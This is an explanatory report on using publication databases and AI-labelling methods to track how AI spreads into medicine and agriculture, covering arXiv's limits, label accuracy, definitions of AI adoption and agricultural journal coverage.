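# Tracking the spread of AI into medicine, agriculture and industry through publication records

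## Why preprint counts miss much of applied AI

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including who published what, when and in which journal, and which earlier works they cited. Research institutes, governments and forecasters use it to track how a technology spreads from the laboratories that invent it to other fields. Many counts of artificial intelligence (AI) papers start with arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post preprints, versions of papers that precede peer review. But much applied AI work appears in medical and agricultural journals, or in trade journals written for people in a particular industry, and little of it reaches arXiv.

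Suppose a hospital's radiologists test an AI program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans and publish the results in a radiology journal. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's biomedical database, would normally list the article, and so would OpenAlex, an open database of several hundred million scholarly works. arXiv would have it only if the radiologists had also posted a preprint there.

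Plant scientists might train a program to recognise rust disease in photographs of wheat leaves and publish the work in an agronomy journal. OpenAlex would probably have a record of the paper, but PubMed might not, because it concentrates on biomedicine. arXiv would have it only if someone on the team posted a preprint, as computer scientists often do.

A dairy magazine reports on a farm whose milking robot uses a camera and a trained model to find its way. The report has no abstract or reference list and is probably not in any of these databases. Yet it is the clearest evidence of practical use, meaning AI at work in a clinic, farm or firm, outside research.

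### arXiv and its subject tags

arXiv holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, statistics, electrical engineering and economics, but it has no section for medicine or agriculture. The closest section, quantitative biology, received fewer than 1,500 new papers from January to June 2025, compared with about 66,000 in computer science, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* for the two fields. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) needed papers from biology, chemistry, medicine and the social sciences, and it excluded arXiv because 73% of arXiv's papers were in computing and mathematical fields.

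arXiv is useful for counting AI papers because it tags them by subject. Authors who submit a paper choose one primary category from a fixed list and may add others, and volunteer editors check the choice. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, treat six of the computer science categories as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, counted every arXiv paper from 2010 to 2019 with at least one of those tags and found 107,380, about a tenth of arXiv's output in those years. Counting primary tags alone gave 85,670.

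Analysts can count papers by category without writing a list of search words or reading abstracts, and the definition keeps pace with the field because authors tag new kinds of work as they submit it. An analyst who wants a wider definition can add categories. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), a paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, uses eleven, including human-computer interaction and "Computers and Society".

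However, the tags mostly record a technique and seldom where it is applied. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* allows applications of machine learning under the machine learning category, and its image-processing category mentions ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging. But no computer science category is dedicated to medicine or farming. If the plant scientists did post their wheat paper, it would probably be filed under computer vision, along with work on face recognition.

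Differences in publishing habits create a wider gap. *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025) summarises a large 2024 survey by Ni and Waltman, which found strong use of preprints in physics, astronomy, mathematics and computer science, but only moderate use in the life and health sciences. In computing, a preprint count gives a fair early view of the formal literature, since about 77% of arXiv's computer science preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, according to an estimate cited in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025). But *Altmetric Attention Scores and Citations of Published Research With or Without Preprints* found that of 5,739 research articles published in 25 high-impact journals in 2022, only 7.4% had a preprint on any server. Among articles unrelated to COVID-19, the share was 3.8%. A preprint count would have missed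 nearly all of the articles in these journals, though top journals are not typical of all journals and habits may have changed since.

The amount of AI research outside arXiv can only be estimated roughly. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, list counts that add up to about 192,000 arXiv papers from 2010 to October 2022 with an AI category as their primary tag. Schoeberl and colleagues ran a classifier trained on arXiv tags over a merged collection of 72.6 million publications and found 2.7 million AI papers, about fourteen times as many. The classifier makes mistakes, and the additional papers include computing research that nobody posted as preprints, so the difference does not measure AI research in medicine and agriculture alone.

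Dunham and colleagues point out that arXiv has grown since 2010 both because the fields it covers have grown and because it has become more popular relative to journals. A faster rise in arXiv counts may therefore only mean that more authors have started posting there.

### Capability and uptake

ArXiv is enough for some forecasts. Preprints, conference papers and test results show much of what the best systems can do. The number of clinics, farms and firms using those systems is a separate quantity, and it can trail capability by years.

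*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports on a 2019 Stanford workshop where more than 150 experts discussed how to measure AI. One participant, Mohsen Bayati, noted that many biomedical informatics methods had not been widely adopted in healthcare despite promising published results. Bayati attributed this partly to the fact that methods that performed well on a metric often did not do as well under real-world constraints. Someone forecasting from the performance figures alone would have expected hospitals to use those methods much sooner.

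AI uptake is hard to measure directly. Surveys are slow and expensive, as Mishra and colleagues note, so some researchers use job advertisements or mentions of AI in earnings calls instead. Publications provide a long and fairly continuous record across many fields. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used this record to track AI through 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024.

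They tracked AI adoption in research, meaning the use of an AI method to collect or analyse a study's data. A radiology department that publishes such a study has shown that it has the data and skills to try the method. Publication doesn't establish that the department uses the method on ordinary patients, and the paper may not mention whether it does.

Publication records also lag behind the work they track. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which builds public research-tracking tools, reported in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that its dashboard had moved from covering 2018–2023 to 2019–2024. Such a tool adds new papers a year at a time, after the papers have already gone through months of research, writing and peer review.

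### What a bibliographic record contains

A bibliographic record is the database entry for one publication. Its contents, called metadata, usually include the title, abstract, authors and their institutions, journal, year, subject terms and reference list. Many records also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps databases match records of the same paper from different suppliers. OpenAlex has more than 450 million records, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), and draws them from PubMed, arXiv, Crossref (a registry where publishers deposit DOIs) and other sources.

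A bibliographic record contains much less than the paper it describes. If the radiologists name their neural network only in the methods section, a search of titles and abstracts will not find their paper. Many records also have no abstract. Castro-Torres and colleagues began with about 266 million works in OpenAlex and excluded some 38 million that were the wrong type of document or had abstracts shorter than 200 characters. The report on the milking robot would be excluded at this step even if OpenAlex had it.

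When the radiologists cite the paper that introduced their neural network, the database can link the two entries, and an analyst can follow that link even if the radiologists' abstract contains no AI term. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) uses these links for papers outside computer science, counting a paper as "AI-referencing" if it cites at least one work in OpenAlex's artificial intelligence subfield, a group of 77 topics.

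A citation link does not show why a paper cites a work, since papers that criticize a method cite it just as papers that use it do. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) therefore used language models to read the sentences that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others can reuse or adapt for many tasks. This requires the text of the citing papers, and the study had very little of it in some fields. It left agricultural and food sciences out of its main results because each sampled paper from 2024 would have had to represent fifteen or more papers.

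### How good is a label?

Researchers rely on AI labels whichever part of the publication record they use. An AI label is a decision, by a person or a program, that a publication counts as AI under a stated definition. A few standard measures describe how far to trust these labels. Suppose careful readers find 100 AI papers in a set of 1,000, and a program labels 120 of the 1,000 as AI.

| | Really AI | Not AI | Total |
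|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not labelled | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of labelled papers that really are AI: 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real AI papers that got the label: 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-AI papers that the program correctly left alone: 860 of 900, or 95.6%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

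F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high F1 score by labelling everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by labelling only a few clear cases (high precision, poor recall).

Kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give. The program and the readers agree on 940 of the 1,000 papers, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program that labelled nothing at all would agree with the readers on 900. If the program had scattered its 120 labels at random, it would have matched the readers on about 12 AI papers and 792 others, 804 in all. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible above it:

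Kappa = (940 − 804) / (1,000 − 804) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the program that labels nothing gets 0. Researchers also calculate kappa between human readers, since a low value there suggests that the definition itself is unclear.

Precision depends on how common AI is in the papers being classified. If the same program, with the same recall and specificity, classifies 1,000 agronomy papers of which only 20 use AI, it finds 16 of them and wrongly labels about 44 others as using AI. It therefore counts about 60 AI papers, three times the true number, and its precision drops to 27%. A precision figure measured on computer science papers therefore cannot be assumed to hold for agriculture.

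### From word lists to language models

Early methods relied on hand-made lists. Toney-Wails and colleagues mention one study that took its papers from 127 AI journals, others that used the proceedings of particular conferences, and one that searched for 43 terms. Such lists miss AI work published in general journals or those of distant fields, and they become outdated as the vocabulary changes. Around 2020 Dunham and colleagues tested a list of 100 terms and patterns against arXiv's tags and found that it caught only 43% of the AI papers, while a classifier trained on the tags caught 85%. By 2024 Toney-Wails and colleagues could give general chatbots a title and abstract and ask whether the paper was about AI, and the answers matched arXiv's tags 94% of the time. The studies of 2025 and 2026 use language models on a far larger scale. Castro-Torres and colleagues had a model extract the sentences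 of each abstract that describe the study's methods, then identify which of those methods were AI. This took 880 million runs of the model. *BioMedJImpact* (2026) uses a language model to screen the abstracts of biomedical articles and turns the results into a rate of AI engagement for each journal. AI engagement is a looser notion than adoption, since it means only that a publication uses AI terms, for whatever reason.

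### The chain behind an estimate

ETO's *New features* remarks that counting last year's AI articles is surprisingly hard because there is no universally accepted way to identify them. The count depends first on the definition, since an essay on the ethics of diagnostic software counts as AI engagement but not as AI adoption. It also depends on coverage, because no method can label a paper that the database lacks. Finally, whether people or software label the papers, some will be wrongly included and others missed, and a careful study corrects for these errors. In the first invented example, multiplying the 120 labelled papers by the precision and dividing by the recall gives the true count of 100. Many published counts skip this correction, which is one reason they disagree.

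Finally, the measured spread of AI depends largely on what the analyst divides by. iAfrica, reporting on the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, gives about 258,000 AI publications, or 40.9% of the computer science publications in OpenAlex. Because this is a share of computer science, it doesn't show how common AI is in radiology or dairy science. Dividing by everything a field publishes also has a drawback. Castro-Torres and colleagues criticise earlier work for counting theoretical and conceptual papers, which analyse no data and so could hardly have adopted AI. If 60 papers in a field of 1,000 use AI and 400 of the rest contain no data analysis, AI's share is 6% of all the papers and 10% of those that could have used it.

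## What counts as an AI publication

The numerator of such a fraction depends on which techniques an analyst counts as AI and how a paper must involve one of them to qualify. An analyst can be strict about one decision and loose about the other. The essay on the ethics of diagnostic software is hard to place because it is about AI but doesn't use it. A hospital study that predicts readmissions with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is also hard to place, because people disagree about whether the method is AI.

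### Engagement, discussion, adoption and development

Castro-Torres and colleagues distinguish three ways in which research can involve AI. In AI adoption, researchers use AI on their own data. In AI discussion, they debate the technology without necessarily using it. In AI development, they create or improve AI technologies. AI engagement covers all three, because a search for AI terms finds papers of each kind. Castro-Torres and colleagues separate these from shallower uses, such as asking a chatbot to check spelling.

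In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) chose to measure engagement with AI. They counted papers that developed new AI theory, used models for tasks in a particular field, or examined AI critically in philosophy and ethics. Nearly 9% of the 2022 papers in their data qualified. They acknowledge that such a count can't show whether scientists are using AI more, since a rise could equally come from people developing it or writing about it.

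Developing AI and adopting it are overlapping categories. Suppose plant scientists redesign a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units) to recognise wheat rust, and then use it to survey fields. They have done both. Castro-Torres and colleagues expect this overlap to be common in engineering and the physical sciences, where building the application is often the research question.

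Their measurements are less precise than their definitions. They used a language model to find AI methods in abstracts but did not instruct it to exclude papers that develop AI, and a paper about a new neural network will describe a neural network among its methods. Their adoption figures therefore probably include a good deal of AI development.

The study measures engagement by searching for 60 terms, and it uses engagement minus adoption as a rough measure of discussion. In the health sciences, the two figures were close until 2014 and neither was consistently higher, so the estimate of discussion could be negative in some years. The 60 terms also leave out "artificial intelligence", so the search would miss an ethics essay that uses only that phrase, even though such an essay clearly counts as discussion under the study's definition.

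### The four AI modes

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2025), in *Tracking AI's Scientific Anatomy*, divide AI papers into four modes. Foundational papers develop new AI methods, Adaptation papers modify AI models to suit a problem in another field, Tool papers apply existing models largely as they are, and Discussion papers refer to AI without using it. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, the same three researchers applied these modes to papers from 2004 to 2024 and counted all but the Discussion papers as AI adoption.

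"Adoption" therefore has a wider meaning there than for Castro-Torres and colleagues. The table applies both sets of definitions to five invented papers. One uses AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

| Paper | Castro-Torres and colleagues | *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* |
|---|---|---|
| A new way to train neural networks, tested on standard images | Development | Foundational, counts as adoption |
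| A network redesigned to spot wheat rust, then used in a survey | Development and adoption | Adaptation, counts as adoption |
| A protein study that runs AlphaFold once | Adoption | Tool, counts as adoption |
| A review of AI in radiology | Discussion | Discussion, left out |
| An essay on the ethics of diagnostic software | Discussion | Discussion, left out |

The difference affects many papers. Of the 697,551 AI papers in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, about half were Tool papers, 41% Adaptation and 9% Foundational. Under the definitions of Castro-Torres and colleagues, most of the Foundational papers would count as development only, and many of the Adaptation papers would count as both development and adoption.

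The Tool papers are probably the most informative for tracking uptake, because a laboratory that can apply an existing model does not need specialists who can build one. About 27% of Tool papers ranked in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of cited journals, compared with 15% of Foundational papers. The researchers warn that this difference may largely reflect the need to cite more than one field, as a paper that applies computer vision to cell biology must, for example.

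Programs often misclassify papers like the review of radiology, even though it looks easy to place. Castro-Torres and colleagues told their human coders that the method of such a review is reviewing the literature, not AI. Their language model still misclassified some reviews of AI applications as studies that used AI. It also made errors on terms such as "autoinducer", a signalling molecule in bacteria that biologists abbreviate to AI.

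Some researchers use fewer categories. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) divides AI papers into development, which includes "studying" AI methods, and use, which means applying existing AI to problems in other fields. This scheme has no category for discussion, so a labeller would have to stretch "studying" to cover the ethics essay or decide that it isn't an AI paper.

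### Which techniques are AI?

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes many correlated measurements, such as the levels of a hundred chemicals in soil samples, and replaces them with a few combined measurements that keep most of the variation. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for AI in 41.3 million natural science papers and name PCA among the most common AI methods. For the years 1991 to 2000 they rank it second, behind neural networks. Castro-Torres and colleagues list PCA as an ordinary statistical term. The two groups also classify logistic regression, ridge regression and several other standard techniques differently, with Hao and colleagues counting them as AI and Castro-Torres and colleagues counting them as non-AI.

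However, neither team used its list to decide which papers were AI. Hao and colleagues compiled theirs by counting the names of techniques in abstracts that their classifier had already labelled AI, so a paper that mentions PCA may have been labelled AI because it also mentions a neural network. Still, they present a 2006 medical study as a correctly labelled AI paper, and the classifier gave much weight to the phrase "independent component analysis" in that study, a technique closely related to PCA. Castro-Torres and colleagues let their language model decide, and their basic instruction did not define AI.

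Whether logistic regression counts as AI depends largely on its purpose. Statisticians who use it to estimate how much smoking raises the risk of a surgical complication would call their work statistics. A team that fits the same equation to half of its patient records and tests the predictions on the other half might well call it machine learning. Searching for "logistic regression" won't separate the two. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that in most fields between a third and a half of AI papers also mention linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

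Elastic net is a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful variables, some of them to zero. It combines two older techniques, lasso and ridge regression. Castro-Torres and colleagues list both as non-AI, yet they describe elastic net as an AI approach that their coders found difficult. They say it adapts without learning from data. That description is odd, because elastic net estimates its weights from data.

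The description better fits their other example, artificial bee colony optimisation, which imitates foraging honeybees. Simulated bees try out candidate solutions, gather around the better ones and abandon those that stop improving. An engineer might use it to lay out an irrigation network. A definition limited to machine learning would exclude it because it needs no data set to learn from. Castro-Torres and colleagues would probably include it, because "swarm intelligence" is one of their 60 terms and they told their coders to count genetic and evolutionary algorithms, which also improve solutions by trial and selection.

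A 1980s expert system might diagnose crop diseases with several hundred if-then rules that specialists wrote by hand. It doesn't learn, but researchers at the time regarded it as AI, and Hao and colleagues rank expert systems as the most common AI method in papers from 1980 to 1990. The International Science Council's *Types of AI and their use in science* (2025) describes AI as a family of approaches to learning, inference and the representation of knowledge, which could include such a system. But Castro-Torres and colleagues don't include "expert system" among their 60 terms, and Duede and colleagues chose their keywords to capture AI "as it is currently conceived".

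### How far human labellers agree

Researchers test their classifiers against human labels, so it matters whether the labellers agree. Hao and colleagues had 12 experts label 1,320 papers, three experts to a paper, and report a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of kappa to more than two labellers) of 0.964. Castro-Torres and colleagues had five coders label 911 abstracts, three to an abstract. They report 75.4% raw agreement and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 on whether the methods were AI. Alpha is similar to kappa and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

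On a yes-or-no question, chance makes two labellers disagree at most about half the time, so a kappa of 0.964 means that two of Hao's experts disagreed on less than 2% of papers. The 75.4% is probably the share of abstracts on which all three coders agreed, because if two coders typically disagreed on the remaining 24.6%, alpha could not exceed about 0.51. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree. If so, two coders would have disagreed on about 16% of abstracts, at least nine times the rate among Hao's experts.

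Hao and colleagues asked only whether each paper was an AI paper. Castro-Torres and colleagues asked first whether the abstract reported or implied any research methods, and then whether those methods relied on AI, going by the coder's "own understanding" of it. They told coders to make their best guess and planned on about 40 seconds per abstract. Most readers would call the review of AI in radiology an "AI paper", but a coder looking for AI methods has to notice that the reviewers used none.

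Both samples contained far more AI papers than a random draw would. Castro-Torres and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of abstracts that their language model had labelled as having AI methods, other methods or no methods. Hao and colleagues describe their sample as random, but their results suggest otherwise. Only 0.75% of the papers in their study received the AI label, so a random group of 60 would usually contain one AI paper or none. But their classifier had an F1 score of 0.978 on one group of 60 medical papers, which is possible only if at least 22 of them were AI papers. With exactly 22, the classifier would have labelled all of them correctly and mislabelled one other paper as AI.

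A surplus of AI papers therefore can't explain the gap alone. The range of subjects may explain part of it. Hao and colleagues sampled six natural sciences, where a labeller can quickly rule out an ordinary laboratory study. Castro-Torres and colleagues gave equal weight to the social sciences and humanities, where authors often leave their methods implicit, and included abstracts that coders had to translate.

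The labellers also differed. Hao's twelve experts all had a background in electrical engineering or computer science, and two of them also had one in physics or biology. They had two to eight years of experience with AI. People with the same training are likely to share an idea of what AI is, which raises agreement whether or not the idea is good. The other team's coders were two engineers, two social scientists and a life scientist. In a pilot test, undergraduates took twice as long as researchers and made more mistakes.

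Nobody has given both tasks to the same people, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed. Other studies suggest that the question asked matters a great deal. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) compared human labels with a program's labels for 100 trials. The labels differed on whether AI was used in only two trials, but in another 28 they differed on whether, or how, people interacted with the AI. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, two language models agreed on whether a paper counted as AI for 93.6% of papers, and on whether it developed or used AI for 27 of 31 (87%). Thirty-one papers are too few for a firm estimate, and only about three of them were development papers.

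Low agreement also limits what a test of a classifier can show. Castro-Torres and colleagues settled disagreements first among the coders and then between the coders and the language model, so the final reference labels are not fully independent of the model they are used to test.

### Narrow and broad definitions

*The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model* (2025) notes that published estimates of adoption range from 0.75% by 2025 to 5.3% as early as 2021. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and fields, and partly because they use different definitions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* applied a strict definition, using a language model to accept a paper only if AI served as a methodological tool, and compared the results with the labels of Hao and colleagues. The two methods agreed almost perfectly on non-AI papers, but the language model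 accepted only 80% of the papers that Hao and colleagues had labelled AI. The other 20% presumably includes papers that merely discuss AI and papers that one of the methods misclassified.

A definition can also restrict subject matter. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) follows the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes AI statistics. It counts a paper only if OpenAlex has tagged it with "AI" or "machine learning", so a tag for computer vision, speech recognition or natural language processing is not enough on its own. This makes the results comparable with the OECD's and keeps out many doubtful papers. But according to the study, a broader definition would include more applied work, and this one could easily exclude the wheat-rust paper.

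The main argument for a narrow definition is that the result has a clear meaning, because every paper that qualifies reports research done with AI. A narrow definition also guards against false positives, which can outnumber real AI papers in fields where AI is rare. A broad definition spares the analyst difficult judgements about what each paper did, and it suits questions about attention, such as which fields are debating AI or where a funder might find critics of it.

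In medicine, scientists do not seem to have talked about AI before they used it, so a broad count would probably have given little early warning of its adoption. In the figures of Castro-Torres and colleagues for the health sciences, engagement clearly exceeded adoption only after 2014, when adoption had been growing for more than two decades. Their measures are rough, however.

A forecaster interested in medicine or agriculture would probably do best to be strict about what a paper does and generous about which techniques count as AI. That means counting Tool and Adaptation papers, including the one on bee colonies, and leaving out essays and reviews. The protein study that runs AlphaFold a single time belongs in this count, because it shows that the tool has reached that laboratory. But under a yes-or-no label it counts the same as a study built entirely around a neural network, so the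 total shows how widely scientists use AI but not how heavily they rely on it. If the biologists had only looked up their protein in a public database of AlphaFold predictions, it would be unclear under either scheme whether they had used AI.

### When methods stop being called AI

Definitions also shift over time, because people tend to stop calling a method AI once it becomes routine. Optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text, is now an ordinary office function, but it is still among the 60 AI terms of Castro-Torres and colleagues. A historian who uses it on old newspapers would therefore count as engaged with AI, though someone classifying publications by their own understanding of AI might disagree.

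The lists of Hao and colleagues show how much the vocabulary has changed. Expert systems fell from first place in the 1980s to third in the 1990s and had left the top ten by 2001–2005. PCA stayed in the top five until 2020, slipped to tenth in 2021–2022 and then dropped off the list. Newer methods may have overtaken PCA, so its fall in rank does not prove that scientists used it less or stopped regarding it as AI. Logistic regression returned to the list in 2024 after an absence of more than thirty years.

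Applying today's vocabulary to old papers makes the growth in AI publications look faster than it was. Duede and colleagues begin in 1985 because research was then turning from hand-written rules towards neural networks, and their keywords reflect the newer approach. A 1987 paper on an expert system could therefore count as non-AI, which would make the early count too low.

Counts based on abstracts could miss some of the recent growth in AI research if authors name AI methods there less often as the methods become common. Castro-Torres and colleagues expected this and tested it on about 348,000 articles from *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers many fields. Among articles published up to 2019, their program found AI methods in 1.1% of abstracts and 5.6% of full texts. For 2020 to 2024, it found them in 4.6% of abstracts and 12.4% of full texts. The rate in abstracts therefore rose from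 about a fifth of the full-text rate to more than a third, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that authors now report AI methods in more standard terms. The fashion for AI may also have encouraged authors to mention it, an effect that could fade.

When analysts use a language model to identify AI publications, the definition of AI depends on the texts used to train the model, so repeating a study with a newer model may change the definition unintentionally. Analysts can guard against this by recording which techniques each paper uses, as well as whether it was classified as AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues had their model list the methods named in each abstract, so others could later recount the same papers with or without principal component analysis (PCA) as an AI method.

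## Which journals the databases cover, with agriculture as the test

Agriculture is a hard test of database coverage because much of its research appears in small national journals, some written for the advisers who take new methods to farmers. Almost any large database would include a paper on wheat rust if it appeared in a Dutch agricultural journal, but most probably would not if it appeared in a Nigerian one.

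### How databases choose

The owners of Web of Science and Scopus, two subscription databases, select whole journals. Web of Science grew out of the Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield founded in 1963 with 613 journals. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, launched Scopus in 2004 with a longer list that included more social science and more non-English journals. Both owners' quality criteria include how often other journals cite the candidate. This puts journals read mainly by farm advisers at a disadvantage, because advisers seldom write papers that could cite them.

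Dimensions, which dates from 2018, adds individual articles, mostly from open sources, and leaves users to judge their quality. OpenAlex is similarly inclusive. A nonprofit launched it in 2022 with data from Microsoft's discontinued academic database, and it now takes new records from Crossref and other sources. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, counted 271.3 million works in the database's main set in November 2025, and another 192 million with poorer metadata in an optional set. Including the optional set increases the denominator for any share of publications by 70%. Even the main set contains 1.7 million library guides and 3.8 million items of "paratext", such as covers and contents pages.

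Semantic Scholar, a free database from the Allen Institute for AI, holds more than 200 million papers, mostly in English. It also supplies the plain text of millions of open-access papers, so researchers can read more than the abstract.

### What agriculture's own databases add

CAB Abstracts, from the nonprofit CABI, has more than eight million records and covers publications, many of them written in languages other than English, from over 120 countries. AGRIS, which national centres compile for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, includes reports and policy briefs as well as papers. AGRICOLA combines the catalogue of the US National Agricultural Library with an index of thousands of journals.

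Ritchie, Young and Sigman (2018), in *A Comparison of Selected Bibliographic Database Subject Overlap for Agricultural Information*, tested these three and five other databases. They drew 30 random references from each of three review articles, on meat science, sustainable diets and soil fungi that help vegetables grow, and searched each database for all 90. Google Scholar had 79, CAB Abstracts 67, Web of Science 62, Scopus 61 and AGRIS 41. AGRICOLA had only 32, no more than a specialised food-science database. With 90 items, a gap of five or six could easily be chance, but CAB Abstracts was clearly ahead of the other two agricultural databases. None of the eight had an article from a meat-marketing trade magazine.

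CAB Abstracts covered soil fungi best, with 25 of 30 items, and sustainable diets worst, with 18. Scopus had 22 of the items on sustainable diets. Research on diets draws on economics, energy and medicine as well as farming. AI research in agriculture is just as mixed, so CAB Abstracts could well miss the part that appears in computing publications.

Ritchie, Banyas and Sevin's follow-up, *A Comparison of Selected Bibliographic Database Search Retrieval for Agricultural Information*, searched the same eight databases by subject, and three librarians judged the relevance of about 2,400 results. AGRICOLA had the highest precision, although it had held few of the 90 known items. CAB Abstracts and Web of Science had the highest recall. Google Scholar found the most items that no other database returned, but almost half of them were irrelevant. A database can therefore return relevant results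 and still lack most of the literature, so any count based on it would be far too low.

### A count of 1,662 journals

Rafols, Madhan and colleagues (2023), in *Technical description of exploratory study on agriculture journals coverage*, counted journals instead of papers. They took 588 journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals and searched Ulrich's, a directory of periodicals, for active online journals on agriculture or horticulture, which gave 2,020. The merged list had 2,232 titles. They kept the 1,662 with an ISSN, the standard number that identifies a periodical, and left out forestry, fisheries and veterinary science. Print-only journals and those without an ISSN are probably the hardest to find in any database, so true coverage of agricultural journals is likely lower than the figures suggest.

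Dimensions covered 1,160 of the journals, CAB Abstracts 805, Scopus 562 and Web of Science 435. The table gives these results as percentages for all countries and for six of them.

| Journals published in | Number | Web of Science | Scopus | CAB Abstracts | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1,662 | 26% | 34% | 48% | 70% |
| Netherlands | 46 | 83% | 96% | 83% | 96% |
| United States | 227 | 33% | 38% | 39% | 68% |
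| Brazil | 101 | 35% | 41% | 72% | 93% |
| India | 122 | 9% | 21% | 45% | 66% |
| Indonesia | 112 | 5% | 8% | 21% | 96% |
| Nigeria | 80 | 1% | 1% | 20% | 36% |

Of the 1,662 journals in the study, Rafols and colleagues report that 1,332 were in at least one of eight databases and 300 were in none, which leaves 30 unaccounted for. They do not explain the difference, but a single wrong digit could have caused it, since the sum would be correct with either 1,362 covered journals or 330 uncovered ones. Their other figures fit both possibilities, so the share of journals in none of the databases is between 18% and 20%.

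The Dimensions figure may be too low, because the researchers matched journals on one ISSN although a journal can have two. They think this missed about 12% of records, so the true total may be nearer 1,300, which would leave fewer journals outside every database. They did not test OpenAlex, but it uses similar open sources, so its coverage is probably closer to that of Dimensions than that of Scopus. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) cites a comparison in which OpenAlex covered African publications better than Scopus or Web of Science did.

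Scopus had 68% of the items in the first test by Ritchie and colleagues but only 34% of these journals. The two results are compatible because the tests used different samples. Ritchie and colleagues started from the reference lists of review articles, and reviewers cite what they can find, often through Scopus or Web of Science. Rafols and colleagues counted journals, so a bulletin with twenty papers a year had the same weight as a journal with a thousand. Scopus therefore probably covers much more than a third of agricultural papers, but less than 68% if we include the papers that reviewers never find.

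Coverage also varies by topic. Rafols, Ciarli and Chavarro, in *Under-reporting research relevant to local needs in the global south*, compared rice research in CAB Abstracts with that in Scopus and Web of Science. Leiden Madtrics' *Why coverage matters* (2023), a blog post from a Leiden University research centre, reports their finding that topics that matter more to rich countries, such as molecular biology, had two to three times the coverage of those that matter more to poor ones, such as protecting plants from pests. A paper on a trial of a phone app that diagnoses rice diseases for smallholders could easily be missing.

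None of these studies measured how much AI research the missing journals contain, so leaving them out could make AI's share look either too high or too low. Small journals might publish less AI work because their authors have less computing equipment. But Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI made up the largest share of national research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria, including some whose agricultural journals Scopus mostly lacks.

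### What goes missing after inclusion

Even when a database includes a paper, its record may lack information an analyst needs. In November 2025, 107 million works in OpenAlex's main set, or 40%, had no abstract. Publishers are a large part of the problem. Borrego and Urbano cite a study which found that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited no abstracts in Crossref in 2023 or 2024. Elsevier publishes *Computers and Electronics in Agriculture*. *Scientometric Analysis of the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture* (Garcia Vazquez, Salomon Torres and Perez Perez, 2021) found more papers on AI in farming in that journal than in any other. OpenAlex may have obtained some of the journal's abstracts elsewhere, but a program that reads abstracts will miss any paper whose abstract is missing.

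The 40% is hard to reconcile with the data of Castro-Torres and colleagues. Their filters, which required an abstract of at least 200 characters, kept 86% of the OpenAlex works they started with in February 2025. By November, only about 60% of works had an abstract of any length. Either OpenAlex lost many abstracts in between, or the filter let empty ones through. Empty abstracts would probably change the AI shares little, because the researchers divide by the number of works that report a research method, which excludes works with empty abstracts. But the study would then use far fewer readable abstracts than its total of 227 million works suggests.

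Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, looked for errors in the records themselves by comparing 6.6 million records from 2021 to 2023 that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. OpenAlex listed 303,582 of them as articles or reviews that Web of Science listed as something else, most often editorials. The team checked 645 of these by hand and found that OpenAlex was wrong about 93.5% of them. Editorials rarely use AI to analyse data, so counting them as articles or reviews lowers AI's share, but they make up under 5% of what OpenAlex calls articles and reviews in this set. Removing them would raise an AI share of 5% to only about 5.2%.

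The two databases gave different publication years for 8.1% of articles and reviews. Many articles have one date for the online version and another for the printed issue, so the databases may both be right. Suppose AI's share of papers grows by 30% a year and a database places 8% of papers a year late. Each year's figure would then include some papers from the year before, when AI was rarer, and would be about 2% too low (4.9% instead of 5%, for example), which would not change a forecast.

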